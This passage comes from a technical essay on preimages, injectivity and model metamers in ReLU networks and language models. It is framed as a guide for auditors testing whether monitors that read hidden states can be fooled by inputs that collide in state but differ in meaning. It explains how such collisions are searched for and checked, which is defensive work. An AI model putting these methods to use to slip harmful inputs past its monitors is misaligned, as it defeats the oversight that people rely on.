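rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it folds the interval in half. A network that applies $T$ ten times needs only 20 neurons, and each application doubles the number of regions, to 1,024 in all. The matrix has full rank in every one of them. Still, 1,024 different inputs produce the output 0.3, one from each region.

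The number of regions is therefore only an upper limit on the number of pieces, and it doesn't determine how large the pieces are. In ResNet-50, any piece that passes through the interior of its region has at least 148,480 dimensions, however many regions there are.

### How many regions a network has

A network with $N$ ReLU neurons has at most $2^N$ regions, because each neuron is either active or inactive. Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, review what is known about the maximum number of regions. Some architectures cannot reach $2^N$, but in others, such as the folding network, the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. A narrow layer restricts how much the layers after it can subdivide the input space. When the number of inputs is close to $N$, shallow networks can have more regions than deep ones.

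Typical networks stay far below the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved a bound on the average number of regions in a cube $C$ of input space. (They count regions by their lists of active neurons. Two neighboring regions occasionally share the same affine map, so a count of distinct linear pieces can be slightly lower.) For a network with $n$ inputs and $N\ge n$ neurons,

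$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{number of regions in } C]}{\mathrm{vol}(C)}\ \le\ \frac{(TN)^n}{n!},$$

where $T$ is now a constant. Depth does not appear in the formula. With fewer neurons than inputs, the bound is $2^N$.

The average runs over random weights and biases, and the theorem makes several assumptions about them:

- The weights have a probability density, and so do the biases once the weights are known.
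- The gradient of each neuron's weighted sum stays below a fixed size on average, and so do its higher moments.
- The biases do not concentrate too much around any value.
- No two connections share a weight. This excludes convolutional networks, though Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result for them.

The cube must also exceed a minimum size. $T$ depends on the limits for gradients and biases, which are not guaranteed to hold after training.

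The bound is easiest to explain for a network with one input. A border between regions lies wherever some neuron's weighted sum crosses zero, so if there are many more borders than neurons, a typical neuron's sum has to cross zero many times. It can do this by swinging over a wide range, which takes large gradients, or by making small oscillations, if the bias happens to place them around zero. Neither is likely at initialization, and both seem hard to produce by training. The folding network's weights are coordinated to produce many crossings only because someone chose them that way.

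Hanin and Rolnick then tested whether training breaks the pattern. They trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons on tasks that should encourage extra regions. On MNIST, they randomized some of the labels, so that the network had to memorize them, and counted regions along lines through the input space. The theory predicts about 96, one per neuron, and the count stayed within a small factor of that. They also trained the network to memorize random labels for random points in a plane, where the theory predicts $96^2/2!=4{,}608$ regions. The count rose somewhat with the amount of memorization but stayed far below the upper limit of $2^{96}$, or about $8\times10^{28}$.

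All these counts are for lines and planes, and the full input space has far more regions. A single layer with $n$ inputs and $N$ neurons, whose weights and biases have no special alignment, has exactly $\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{N}{i}$ regions. For the larger MNIST layer that Behrmann and colleagues studied, with 784 inputs and 3,500 neurons, this exceeds $10^{800}$, so no auditor can visit every region even if the network is typical.

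### Exact and approximate preimages

Forets and Schilling give an exact algorithm that works backward from the state. It starts with a target set of outputs described by linear inequalities, $Cy\le d$, which can be a single point. Undoing the affine part of a layer, $y=Wx+b$, is easy, because the matching inputs are those with $CWx\le d-Cb$. Undoing the ReLU takes much more computation, because the algorithm goes through every combination of positive and nonpositive coordinates. The positive coordinates have to match the target, and each of the others may take any value up to zero, as long as the target allows a zero there. Each combination gives a polyhedron, which the next layer down splits again. With $k$ layers of $n$ neurons, there are up to $2^{kn}$ pieces. Forets and Schilling observed that most pieces are empty in networks with many neurons per layer, but the algorithm still has to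 check them.

On a tiny network, the method found inputs that sampling would probably miss. Forets and Schilling trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to approximate $x^2/20$ for inputs between −20 and 20. They then computed which inputs give an output between 100 and 105 and found two intervals, from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48, both far outside the training range. For the true function, the intervals are −45.83 to −44.72 and 44.72 to 45.83.

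In *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Nancy, Maillet and Barbier (2022) derive formulas for the entire preimage of a single output. When a layer has $N$ inputs and only $M$ outputs, their solution contains $N-M$ free variables, one for each dimension the layer discards. But a layer with $M$ outputs can require solving $2^M$ systems of equations, and they conclude that the exact method is impractical for large networks.

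Approximation is much faster. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared its approximate tool with an exact method on a network that assigns a car to one of four parking lots. The network has two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons. The exact method took 3,175 seconds on average to find all positions that lead to a given lot, and its answer consisted of about 13 polytopes. PREMAP took about 1.1 seconds to find four polytopes that covered 94.5% of the area. The exact method could not handle networks with two layers of 64 neurons.

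PREMAP replaces each ReLU with a pair of straight lines. If a neuron's weighted sum $z$ is known to lie between $l<0$ and $u>0$, then for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\alpha z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

Chaining these bounds through the network gives one affine function below each output and another above it. Suppose the preimage is the set of inputs for which an output is at least zero. An input certainly belongs to the preimage if the lower function is at least zero there, and certainly does not if the upper function is negative. To bring the two functions closer together, the tool picks a neuron that could be either active or inactive and splits the region into those two cases, which removes the error from bounding that neuron.

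The newer version, PREMAP2, still handles only small problems. In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) applied it to 32×32-pixel images of traffic signs. They let only a rectangle of between 3×3 and 6×6 pixels vary, which is at most 108 of the image's 3,072 color values, and looked for the pixel values that leave the predicted class unchanged. For a small convolutional network, PREMAP2 covered 90% of the preimage within ten minutes in 70% of cases, compared with 36% for the original PREMAP. That network's first layer alone has 28,800 neurons that may need splitting.

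These tools are also hard to apply to monitors because they measure progress by volume, and the preimage of one exact state has no volume if any neuron is active, since each active neuron imposes an equation. An auditor could instead look for all inputs whose states lie within some tolerance of the given one, which is also closer to what a monitor can distinguish. That target is a box, so the tools accept it in principle. But a state of 2,048 numbers requires 4,096 inequalities, compared with three in the parking problem. PREMAP also estimates volumes by drawing random inputs and counting those that reach the target, and almost none would reach such a small box.

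### How wide a layer must be to avoid all collisions

An auditor can check whether a layer has any collisions at all without computing preimages. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2021) shows that a ReLU layer without biases has no collisions exactly when, for every input $x$, the neurons whose weighted sums are zero or positive have weight vectors that span the whole input space.

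To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose $x$ and $x'$ give the same state, and take a neuron whose weighted sum at their midpoint is at least zero. That sum is the average of the sums at $x$ and $x'$. If either sum is positive, the equal outputs force both to be the same positive number. If neither is positive, both must be zero because their average is at least zero. Either way the two sums are equal, so the neuron's weight vector is perpendicular to $x-x'$. If such vectors span the space, then $x=x'$. Conversely, if the weight vectors of the active neurons in some region don't span the space, the region has an invariant direction and therefore collisions.

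An injective layer therefore needs at least $2n$ neurons for $n$ inputs, because each direction must activate at least $n of them and the opposite direction activates the others. The layer that outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$ for each input $x_i$ achieves this minimum.

A layer with random weights needs more neurons to be injective. Suppose the weights are independent draws from a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. Any $n$ weight vectors then span the space with probability 1, so the layer is injective if and only if every direction activates at least $n$ neurons. A direction fixed in advance activates about half of the neurons, so slightly more than $2n$ would usually be enough for that direction. But the condition must also hold for the worst direction chosen after seeing the weights.

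A simple argument shows that a large random layer needs at least $3n$ neurons to be injective. By Cover's theorem, if such a layer has fewer than $2n$ neurons, some direction almost surely turns all of them off. In a layer with fewer than $3n$ neurons, some direction therefore turns off nearly $2n$ and leaves fewer than $n$ active. Puthawala and colleagues showed that, as the dimensions grow, the probability of injectivity tends to 0 with at most 3.3 neurons per input and to 1 with at least 10.5. Later work lowered the upper figure to 9.091.

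Researchers disagreed about where the threshold lies between these bounds. One prediction, based on a topological quantity called the Euler characteristic, was 8.34 neurons per input. Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2024), in *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, used statistical physics instead. They treated the number of active neurons as the energy of a direction, so that finding the worst direction means finding a lowest-energy state. Physicists already had a model with this energy, the spherical perceptron, and powerful but non-rigorous methods for solving it. These methods gave a threshold near 6.698. Maillard and colleagues also proved that about 7.65 neurons per input are enough, which ruled out 8.34.

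In *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* (October 2026), Xie proved that a sharp threshold exists and that the formula from physics determines it. Let $e(\alpha)$ be the smallest number of neurons active in any input direction, divided by the input dimension $n$, in the limit of large layers with $\alpha n$ neurons. The threshold is the value of $\alpha$ at which $e(\alpha)=1$. As $n$ grows, the probability that the layer is injective tends to 0 below the threshold and to 1 above it. The proof places the threshold between 4 and 7, and evaluating the formula numerically gives about 6.698.

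Xie's proof replaces the minimum with a smoother quantity. If $H(u)$ is the number of neurons that direction $u$ activates, the soft minimum is

$$-\frac1\beta\log\int e^{-\beta H(u)}\,du,$$

where the integral averages over all directions. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to directions with few active neurons. By comparing layers of nearby dimensions, Xie bounds the expected logarithm from below. Gradually transforming the random layer into a simpler, solvable model bounds it from above, and the two bounds agree. It remains to show that directions close to the worst one take up enough of the sphere to influence the average, so that the soft minimum approaches the true one. The theorem concerns the limit of large layers. It gives no probability for a layer of a particular size, and it leaves open what happens exactly at the threshold.

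### From random layers to a trained one

The larger MNIST layer has 3,500 neurons for 784 inputs, or about 4.5 per input. A Gaussian layer would need around 5,250 neurons to reach a ratio of 6.698, so by this standard the MNIST layer should have collisions. This prediction relies on the numerical value of 6.698, because 4.5 lies between the proved bounds of 4 and 7. The unbounded preimages in Behrmann and colleagues' experiment show that the layer does have collisions.

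The agreement is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. At a typical input, a Gaussian layer of this size without biases would activate half its neurons, or 1,750. The trained layer activated only about 784, so it was much closer to having collisions than the Gaussian layer would be.

Biases make the position of an input, and not only its direction, affect which neurons are active, and the active neurons have to span the space at every point. The pair $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ distinguishes all numbers, but $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)$ both give zero for everything from −1 to 1. The neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-\tfrac12)$ together distinguish all numbers, although the first, the only one with a nonnegative bias, cannot do so alone. Puthawala and colleagues are therefore not quite right that a layer with biases is injective only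 if its neurons with nonnegative biases are enough by themselves.

Global injectivity also covers every point in space, whereas real images occupy a small part of it. As Puthawala and colleagues note, a layer that applies ReLU directly to each input is injective as long as all the inputs are positive. The worst direction in a random layer may not resemble any image. (The inputs of a language model are sequences of discrete tokens, so its injectivity is a separate question.)

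In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved that deciding whether a ReLU layer is injective is coNP-complete, even without biases and with at most two nonzero weights per neuron, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their algorithm takes on the order of $(n+1)^n$ steps for $n$ inputs, times a polynomial factor, which is too many to run for 784 inputs. Proving that a layer is not injective can be much easier, because it only requires finding one region where the weight vectors of the active neurons don't span the input space. Counting the active neurons for each test image may already reveal such a region.

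A network is injective if all its layers are, but it can also be injective when some of them aren't. For example, a second ReLU directly after a first loses no information, because it receives only nonnegative numbers and leaves them unchanged. If the state has fewer numbers than the input, as in ResNet-50, some different inputs in the whole input space must produce the same state, and the remaining question is how different those inputs can be.

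### How far sets of equal confidence extend

Some evidence on this comes from work on a related set, the images to which a classifier assigns the same confidence. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) explored such sets with a method called level-set traversal. It starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves toward a target image of another class, such as a Scottish terrier. At each step, the method computes the gradient of the classifier's loss for "goose" and removes the part of the intended move that lies along this gradient, so the remaining move should leave the confidence almost unchanged. It then makes a small correction for any confidence lost to curvature, and stops if the confidence falls too far below its starting value.

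Balasubramanian and colleagues tested ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer DeiT-S. Adversarial training teaches a model to keep its answer when an image changes slightly. They used about 1,000 source images from the ImageNet collection and five targets for each. The table converts their distances to gray levels. Path confidence is the average confidence in the source class along the straight line from the source to the final image. Triangle confidence is the same average over the triangle between the source and two final images.

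| Model | Typical distance from final image to target (gray levels) | Confidence at source | Path confidence | Triangle confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 2.0 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 2.8 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 11.7 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

For the ordinary ResNet-50, the final image differs from the terrier photograph by about two gray levels per pixel value, and the model still classifies it as a goose with high confidence. That result alone is not new, because one could equally call the final image a terrier with a tiny adversarial change. Such changes are a well-known sign of too much sensitivity, the opposite of invariance.

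The path between the images is better evidence of invariance. Along the straight line from goose to terrier, the confidence in "goose" stays high nearly all the way and drops quickly just beyond the final image. With ordinary adversarial examples, by contrast, the median confidence fell almost to zero partway along the line. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested this on 1,000 pairs, each made up of an image changed slightly so that ResNet-50 assigned it to another class and a real image of that class. With level-set traversal, straight high-confidence paths lead from one source image to images of many unrelated classes.

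Adversarial training made the region between these arms more uniform in ResNet-50. Within the triangles, 79% of the sampled points had confidence at most 0.1 below the source's, compared with 51% for the ordinary model. In DeiT-S, adversarial training instead lowered this share from 67% to 43%, and visible traces of the source remained in the final images.

None of these image pairs is known to produce the same internal state, which is what would hide the difference from a monitor. Confidence in one class is a single number, so keeping it fixed typically removes only one of the 150,528 dimensions along which an image can vary. Keeping ResNet-50's final state fixed can remove up to 2,048. Two images with the same confidence can therefore have very different states, and a probe that reads those states might easily tell the goose from the near-terrier.

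## Search for images and sounds that collide but differ in meaning

A large preimage is harmless if all its members mean the same thing. The goose and the near-terrier differ in meaning, but their states probably differ too. An auditor needs pairs that have the same state but different meanings.

Jacobsen and colleagues put both conditions into their definition of an invariance-based adversarial example. Let $G$ be the network up to the point of interest, which can be a layer, the logits or the final decision, and let $x$ be a reference input. A different input $x^*$ is an invariance-based adversarial example if

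$$G(x^*)=G(x)\quad\text{and}\quad o(x^*)\ne o(x),$$

where $o$ is the oracle. The choice of $G$ matters a great deal. Because the layer preimage lies inside the logit preimage, and the logit preimage inside the decision preimage, an example at a layer is also an example at the logits and the decision, but the reverse need not hold. For the decision, the definition asks for very little. If the network classifies $x$ correctly, any misclassified input that gets the same label qualifies, so nearly every imperfect classifier has such examples. An example at a layer is a collision that no monitor of that layer can resolve.

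Ordinary adversarial examples change the decision while the oracle's label stays the same. One image can be of both types relative to different references. The near-terrier, for example, is one type relative to the terrier and the other relative to the goose. For a monitor, it matters only whether the image's state matches that of an image with another meaning, not how the image was made.

### Swap half the code of an invertible network

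In an ordinary network, finding other inputs that produce the same state is hard because the layers discard the information that would distinguish them. Jacobsen and colleagues avoided this problem by building a classifier in which every layer is invertible. Its final code $z=F(x)$ has as many numbers as the input, and running the network backward recovers the input from the code. The network classifies an image using only a small part of the code, $z_s$, which contains one logit per class, and ignores the rest, $z_n$.

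This makes it easy to compute other members of a logit preimage. Take $z_s$ from image A and $z_n$ from image B, join them, and invert:

$$x^*=F^{-1}\bigl(z_s(A),\,z_n(B)\bigr).$$

The new image has A's logits by construction, but what it looks like has to be checked by generating it. If the network had encoded everything that distinguishes the classes in $z_s$, the image would show an object of A's class, perhaps with B's style or background.

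Instead, the new images looked like B. This happened with handwritten digits from MNIST and with photographs from ImageNet, where the swap left all 1,000 class probabilities unchanged. Most of the new images were recognizable, with occasional colored artifacts. The network was also a reasonable classifier, with an error rate of 0.39% on MNIST and 29.5% on ImageNet, where the standard networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 had error rates of 30.4% and 24.7%.

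Jacobsen and colleagues also ran a test in which a formula serves as the oracle. The inputs were points in 100 dimensions, at a distance of either 1 or 10 from the origin, and an invertible network had to tell which of the two spheres each point was on. After training on 500,000 points, it classified 100,000 new ones without error. But swapping codes revealed planes in which a point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

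A simpler classifier that they describe shows how such a failure can coexist with perfect accuracy. It measures a point's distance from the origin using only the first 99 coordinates and compares the result with 5.5, halfway between the two radii. For a typical point on the outer sphere, the 99 coordinates give about 9.95, so leaving one out hardly matters. A random outer point is misclassified only if the absolute value of its last coordinate is larger than about 8.35. The probability of that is below $10^{-25}$, so no realistic number of random test points would expose the failure. But if someone takes a point on the inner sphere and raises only its last coordinate until it reaches the outer sphere, the classifier's output doesn't change.

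The network still contains the information missing from its logits. A second classifier, trained on $z_n$ alone, had an error rate of 0.34% on MNIST, slightly lower than that of the logits. On the spheres, it did not share the failure in the plane that the swap had revealed in the original classifier. A monitor that reads the whole code can tell the swapped image from A, although one that reads only the logits cannot. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a partial reading can miss the distinction, but no evidence that hidden layers lose it. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to the usual training objective, which does not push a network to use further evidence once it gets the labels right, and they propose a different loss.

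Jacobsen and colleagues also tested an ordinary ResNet-152 to check that invertible networks aren't a special case. It has no inverse, so they used gradient descent to adjust the pixels of various images until the 1,000 logits came close to those of a chosen image. The images again kept content unrelated to the logits. However, the match is only approximate, and such a search can succeed by making tiny changes that the network is oversensitive to. They also judged all the pictures by eye and didn't study what other people saw in them.

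### Metamers and what people recognize in them

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues matched hidden states at many depths and ran the missing human studies. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same color. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same state as a natural image or sound at a chosen stage of a network.

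To make one, Feather and colleagues recorded the state $A$ that a natural input produces. They then started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted it to reduce

$$\frac{\lVert A-A'\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert},$$

where $A'$ is the state of the adjusted input. The noise served as a neutral start that favors no class of object. Some networks have connections that carry information around a layer. In these, the researchers matched only stages where all the branches come together, which makes the matched state a complete reading for everything later in the network. A close match at such a stage then carries through to the final decision.

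A metamer had to meet two criteria to be used. First, it had to match the original more closely than chance would predict. To set that baseline, Feather and colleagues drew a million random pairs of training examples and measured the similarity between the two states in each pair, using two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio. The similarity between the metamer's state and the original's had to fall outside the range of the random pairs on all three measures. Second, the network had to give the metamer the same label as the original.

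In the main experiments, people then classified what they saw or heard. The images came from 400 photographs, 25 for each of 16 categories such as "bear" and "bicycle", and the sounds came from 400 two-second clips of speech.

| Networks | Number of networks | Participants | Possible answers | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision, trained on ImageNet | 5 | 22 | 16 categories | 6.25% |
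| Vision, trained on larger collections | 5 | 21 | 16 categories | 6.25% |
| Hearing, trained on speech | 2 | 20 | 793 words | 0.13% |

People recognized metamers from most networks' early stages, which closely resembled the originals. Recognition fell with depth and came close to chance at the latest stages of the vision networks, although the networks still recognized the metamers. It also fell sharply for the speech networks. The task was not too hard, since participants in an earlier laboratory test had classified natural photographs correctly 88.8% of the time. Four networks trained without labels gave similar results, and metamers from networks trained to rely less on texture were no easier for people to recognize.

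Many late-stage metamers look or sound like noise, and people's wrong answers to the images showed no reliable pattern. Such a metamer meets the definition by Jacobsen and colleagues only if the oracle has a label for "nothing recognizable". For a monitor, these metamers are less serious than a collision between two recognizable objects. The monitor does no damage if it passes noise that shares its state with a harmless photograph, and it raises a false alarm if the photograph is harmful. The dangerous collision is between a harmless input and a recognizably harmful one, and these experiments weren't designed to look for it.

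These experiments show that auditing an early layer and a late layer of the same network can give very different results. Inputs that match the original at a late layer can still be ones that people would never confuse with it, which is usually not true of inputs that match at an early layer. To find where a network starts to lose information, an auditor can repeat the search at each layer and look for a drop in how well people recognize the matched inputs.

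### Invariances peculiar to one network

Feather and colleagues also gave each network's metamers to the other networks. The other networks mostly failed to recognize them, although networks trained on the same task should have succeeded if each had learned only the invariances that the task requires. For example, the late-stage metamers of an ordinary ResNet-50 were generally unrecognizable to the other vision networks. Many of the invariances therefore seem to be specific to a single network. Across 219 stages of the vision networks, people and other networks largely recognized the same metamers. Training a network against small adversarial changes made its metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognize, but not fully recognizable.

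If so, an input that matches the original in several networks at once should look more natural, because it has to lie in the overlap of their preimages. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this by adjusting a single image to match the original in each of several networks in turn. With four convolutional networks, even late-stage metamers remained recognizable. Other networks correctly labeled late-stage metamers from the successful ensembles about 42% of the time, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. An ensemble of ordinary vision transformers didn't show this benefit. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often failed to recognize. Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with networks, so this last result doesn't show whether people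 would recognize those images.

Matches transfer better between related networks. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) made 9,000 metamers with 80 networks from 15 architectural families. They matched the brain responses that a model predicts from each network's features, which give only a partial reading of the network's internal state. On their mismatch scale, 0 means identical predictions and 1 is the average squared distance between the predictions for two unrelated images. The average mismatch was 0.087 within the family that produced a metamer and 0.413 in other families.

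The transfer was also lopsided. Metamers made with the VGG family of networks preserved the predicted responses of other families fairly well, but other families' metamers did poorly on VGG. The MobileNet family showed the reverse pattern. An auditor therefore has to search for collisions on the monitored network itself, because testing it only with collisions found on a different network isn't enough to clear it.

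Similar searches work on data other than images and sounds. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph using each node's features and the edges between nodes. They kept the edges fixed and searched for new features that produce the same first-layer state. In Cora, one of their five datasets, a standard graph network gave 96.4% of the nodes the same label as before, although the new and old features had a cosine similarity of only 0.114, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. When the search targeted deeper layers, the mismatch between the change in the features and the change in the network's answers grew.

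Xu and colleagues treat this as excessive invariance, but low cosine similarity is a poor substitute for an oracle's judgment that the meaning has changed. Their data suggest that the new features kept much of the original meaning. They retrained six types of network on metamers from another dataset, PubMed, and tested them on the original data. Accuracy was between 71% and 78%, not far below the 76% to 78% for networks trained on the original features. The networks could hardly have learned the task if the metamers had lost the information that determines the labels.

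The same researchers also searched for structural metamers, which are graphs with different edges but the same state. The search returned graphs almost identical in structure to the originals, yet only about 80% of the labels agreed. The researchers conclude that structural metamers don't seem to exist for the two architectures they tested. The failed search is weak evidence for that conclusion. Edges are either present or absent, which makes gradient-based search difficult, so the search could have gotten stuck even if collisions exist.

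### Would such inputs ever occur?

One objection is that metamers look like static, and nobody sends static to a real system. Ono and colleagues warn that images generated from noise may test how a network behaves on inputs unlike its training data, and that their findings may not hold for more natural images. If the objection is right, a network could map a huge number of inputs to the same internal state without ever confusing two inputs that matter.

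Part of the noise comes from the search. A preimage contains many images, and a search that starts from noise and doesn't favor natural images tends to stop at a noisy one. When Feather and colleagues made the search favor smooth images, people recognized the resulting metamers more often, though still much less often than natural photographs. The change also made the states harder to match. At one early network stage, the strongest smoothness preference produced only 2 acceptable metamers out of 400.

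Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, avoided static in a different way, by searching only among images from a generator trained on natural pictures. For one output unit of a network, such as the "cup" unit of ResNet-50, their method looks for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image but produce nearly the same response. It ranks candidates on both goals and keeps the best compromises, without needing gradients. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it found images that differed from the reference by an average of about 178 gray levels per pixel value, more than most pairs of ImageNet photographs differ from each other.

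Searching for differences between pixels mostly changed the images' brightness and contrast. Searching for differences in a middle layer produced new textures and colors, and searching in a late layer produced new viewpoints or several copies of the object. In a test with 12 possible answers, 25 participants recognized images from the adversarially trained network more often than those from the ordinary one.

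These images are less noisy than metamers, but they are weaker evidence of collisions. The method tries to preserve the response of only one unit, and even that response fell by 34% on average. When the method seeks differences in a late layer, it pushes the state at that layer away from the reference, which gives a monitor there a larger difference to detect. Many of the changes that Tausani and colleagues found are also ones that a good classifier should ignore, just as it should still recognize a cup seen from another side.

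Recognizable pictures are more direct evidence against the objection. Behrmann and colleagues made a "6" and a "4" from a "3", and both matched the "3" exactly in the first layer. The swapped ImageNet pictures by Jacobsen and colleagues are also recognizable, although they match only in the logits. Preimages can therefore contain recognizable images with the wrong meaning. But all of these images were constructed, so they don't show that ordinary use would ever produce one.

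Some near-collisions occur among existing pictures that nobody altered to fool a network. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP, a widely used model trained to match images with captions, represents almost identically. To find pairs that look different, it also used DINOv2, a network trained on images alone, and kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2.

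A benchmark built from such pairs covers nine kinds of difference, including the direction an object faces, the number of objects and the presence of a feature. *un²CLIP* (2025) describes 15 pairs of each kind, with captions that a model must match to the images. One version of CLIP got 17 of the 135 pairs right (12.6%), according to *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025). Further training to bring its representations closer to DINOv2's raised this to 21 pairs. The benchmark includes only pairs chosen for being hard for CLIP, so the score doesn't measure how often CLIP fails in general.

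A high cosine similarity also doesn't make the pairs exact collisions. If both vectors have length 1, a similarity of 0.95 still allows a distance of 0.32 between them, and a probe might easily detect a difference of that size. The comparison also covers only CLIP's final vector for each image. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) uses these pairs to study why models that combine vision and language miss visible details. It found that CLIP's early layers mainly encode colors and simple patterns and its later layers whole scenes, so a detail missing from the final vector may still be present in an earlier layer.

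The objection is therefore right that the noisy metamers don't predict everyday failures, but wrong that preimages contain only noise. None of these experiments found two unaltered photographs with different meanings and exactly the same hidden state, so the evidence for natural collisions is limited to near-collisions and to a reading that leaves out much of the network.

### Check a candidate pair

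When an auditor's search returns a pair that seems to collide, the states will almost never be exactly equal, because gradient descent only approaches a match. The comparison with random pairs that Feather and colleagues used is a sensible first filter, but a monitor may still be able to tell apart two inputs that pass it. For example, the states $(100,1,0)$ and $(100,0,1)$ have a correlation above 0.999 because one large entry dominates, yet a linear probe with weights $(0,1,-1)$ gives them scores of 1 and −1.

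The auditor should therefore compare the remaining difference with two distances. The first is the typical squared distance between unrelated images, which equals 1 on the scale that Ono and colleagues used. This comparison shows whether the search made real progress. The second, a stricter standard, is how far the state moves when the same image undergoes a change that the monitor must tolerate anyway, such as being saved again in a slightly different format. A remaining difference well below this second distance is unlikely to help a monitor much. It is also worth training a new probe on some of the candidate pairs and testing it on the rest. If the probe can tell the constructed inputs from their references, the states still differ systematically, even if every pair passed the correlation test.

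The search treats pixel values as continuous numbers, but an ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 whole numbers. Rounding to those numbers can break a collision that the search found. For example, a network might have two inputs and the state $x_1+\sqrt2\,x_2$. Infinitely many real-valued inputs, forming a line, share each state. But if the network can receive only whole numbers, no two different inputs share a state, because $\sqrt2$ is irrational.

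Rounding cannot remove all collisions from a large image network. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels takes $150{,}528\times8=1{,}204{,}224$ bits to store, while ResNet-50's final state of 2,048 numbers takes 65,536 bits at the usual 32 bits per number. There are at least $2^{1{,}138{,}688}$ times as many possible images as possible states, so many storable images must collide exactly. But this count doesn't show whether those images differ in meaning, or guarantee that the particular pair an auditor is examining still collides after rounding.

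To find out whether a collision survives rounding, the auditor has to round the image, save it, load it through the same resizing and scaling steps as the real system, and compute the state again. The new difference should pass the same tests as before. If it doesn't, the auditor can restart the search from the rounded image or look for another pair, but shouldn't report the original as a collision that would occur in the deployed monitor. Audio needs the same check because sound files also store rounded values.

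The last step is to ask people what the inputs are. Feather and colleagues could see the largest effects by looking at examples informally before each experiment, but they found it hard to predict the results with certainty. The judges should not know which input is the original or what the search was meant to achieve. Some trials should show unaltered inputs, to confirm that the judges can do the task, and some should have an obvious answer, to catch judges who aren't paying attention. Feather and colleagues required participants to get at least 15 of 16 trials with an obvious answer right.

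An auditor should also let people answer "none of these". A task that forces a choice among 16 categories can give above-chance scores even for badly distorted images, and it hides the difference between an input that looks like another object and one that looks like nothing. The categories have to match the distinction the monitor is supposed to make. If two harmless pictures of different dog breeds share a state, that is not an error in a monitor for violent images. Other networks can screen many candidates with little human effort, since their labels tend to agree with people's, but they have blind spots too, so the pairs in an audit report need human labels.

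## Test a language model for exact collisions

An image can change gradually in many directions, but a prompt can change only by whole tokens. With a vocabulary $\mathcal V$ and a limit of $K$ tokens, the number of possible prompts is

$$|\mathcal V|+|\mathcal V|^2+\dots+|\mathcal V|^K,$$

which is enormous but finite. Finitely many prompts fit into even a single number without a collision, provided that the number has unlimited precision. Counting dimensions therefore can't show that a language model has collisions.

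Likewise, the earlier example $x_1+\sqrt2\,x_2$ has collisions among real-valued inputs but none among whole-number inputs, although these can give close values, such as 99 for $(99,0)$ and about 98.995 for $(0,70)$. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) draws this distinction for transformers. Attention, normalization and linear layers can all map different vectors to the same output if any vector is allowed as input, but a language model receives only the embeddings of actual tokens, and it can be invertible on those inputs.

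### Almost every choice of weights separates all prompts

In October 2025, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that exact collisions are not merely rare in such models. Their theorem concerns decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last token's state after the top layer, for a prompt $s$ and a model with parameters $\theta$. The parameters start at random values and go through any fixed number $T$ of gradient descent steps. Then, with probability 1,

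$$s\ne s'\ \Longrightarrow\ r(s;\theta_T)\ne r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all pairs of prompts at once. Every state that the model produces at that place has a preimage of exactly one prompt.

A toy model shows why random weights have this effect. Give each token a one-number embedding, $E_a$, $E_b$ and so on, and let the last position add to its own embedding $w$ times the average of all embeddings in the prompt. The prompt "a b" then has the state $E_b+w(E_a+E_b)/2$, and "b b" has $E_b+wE_b$. The difference is

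$$\frac{w\,(E_a-E_b)}{2},$$

which is zero only if $w=0$ or $E_a=E_b$. Each condition describes a flat plane in the three-dimensional space of parameters, and a random point has probability zero of landing on a plane.

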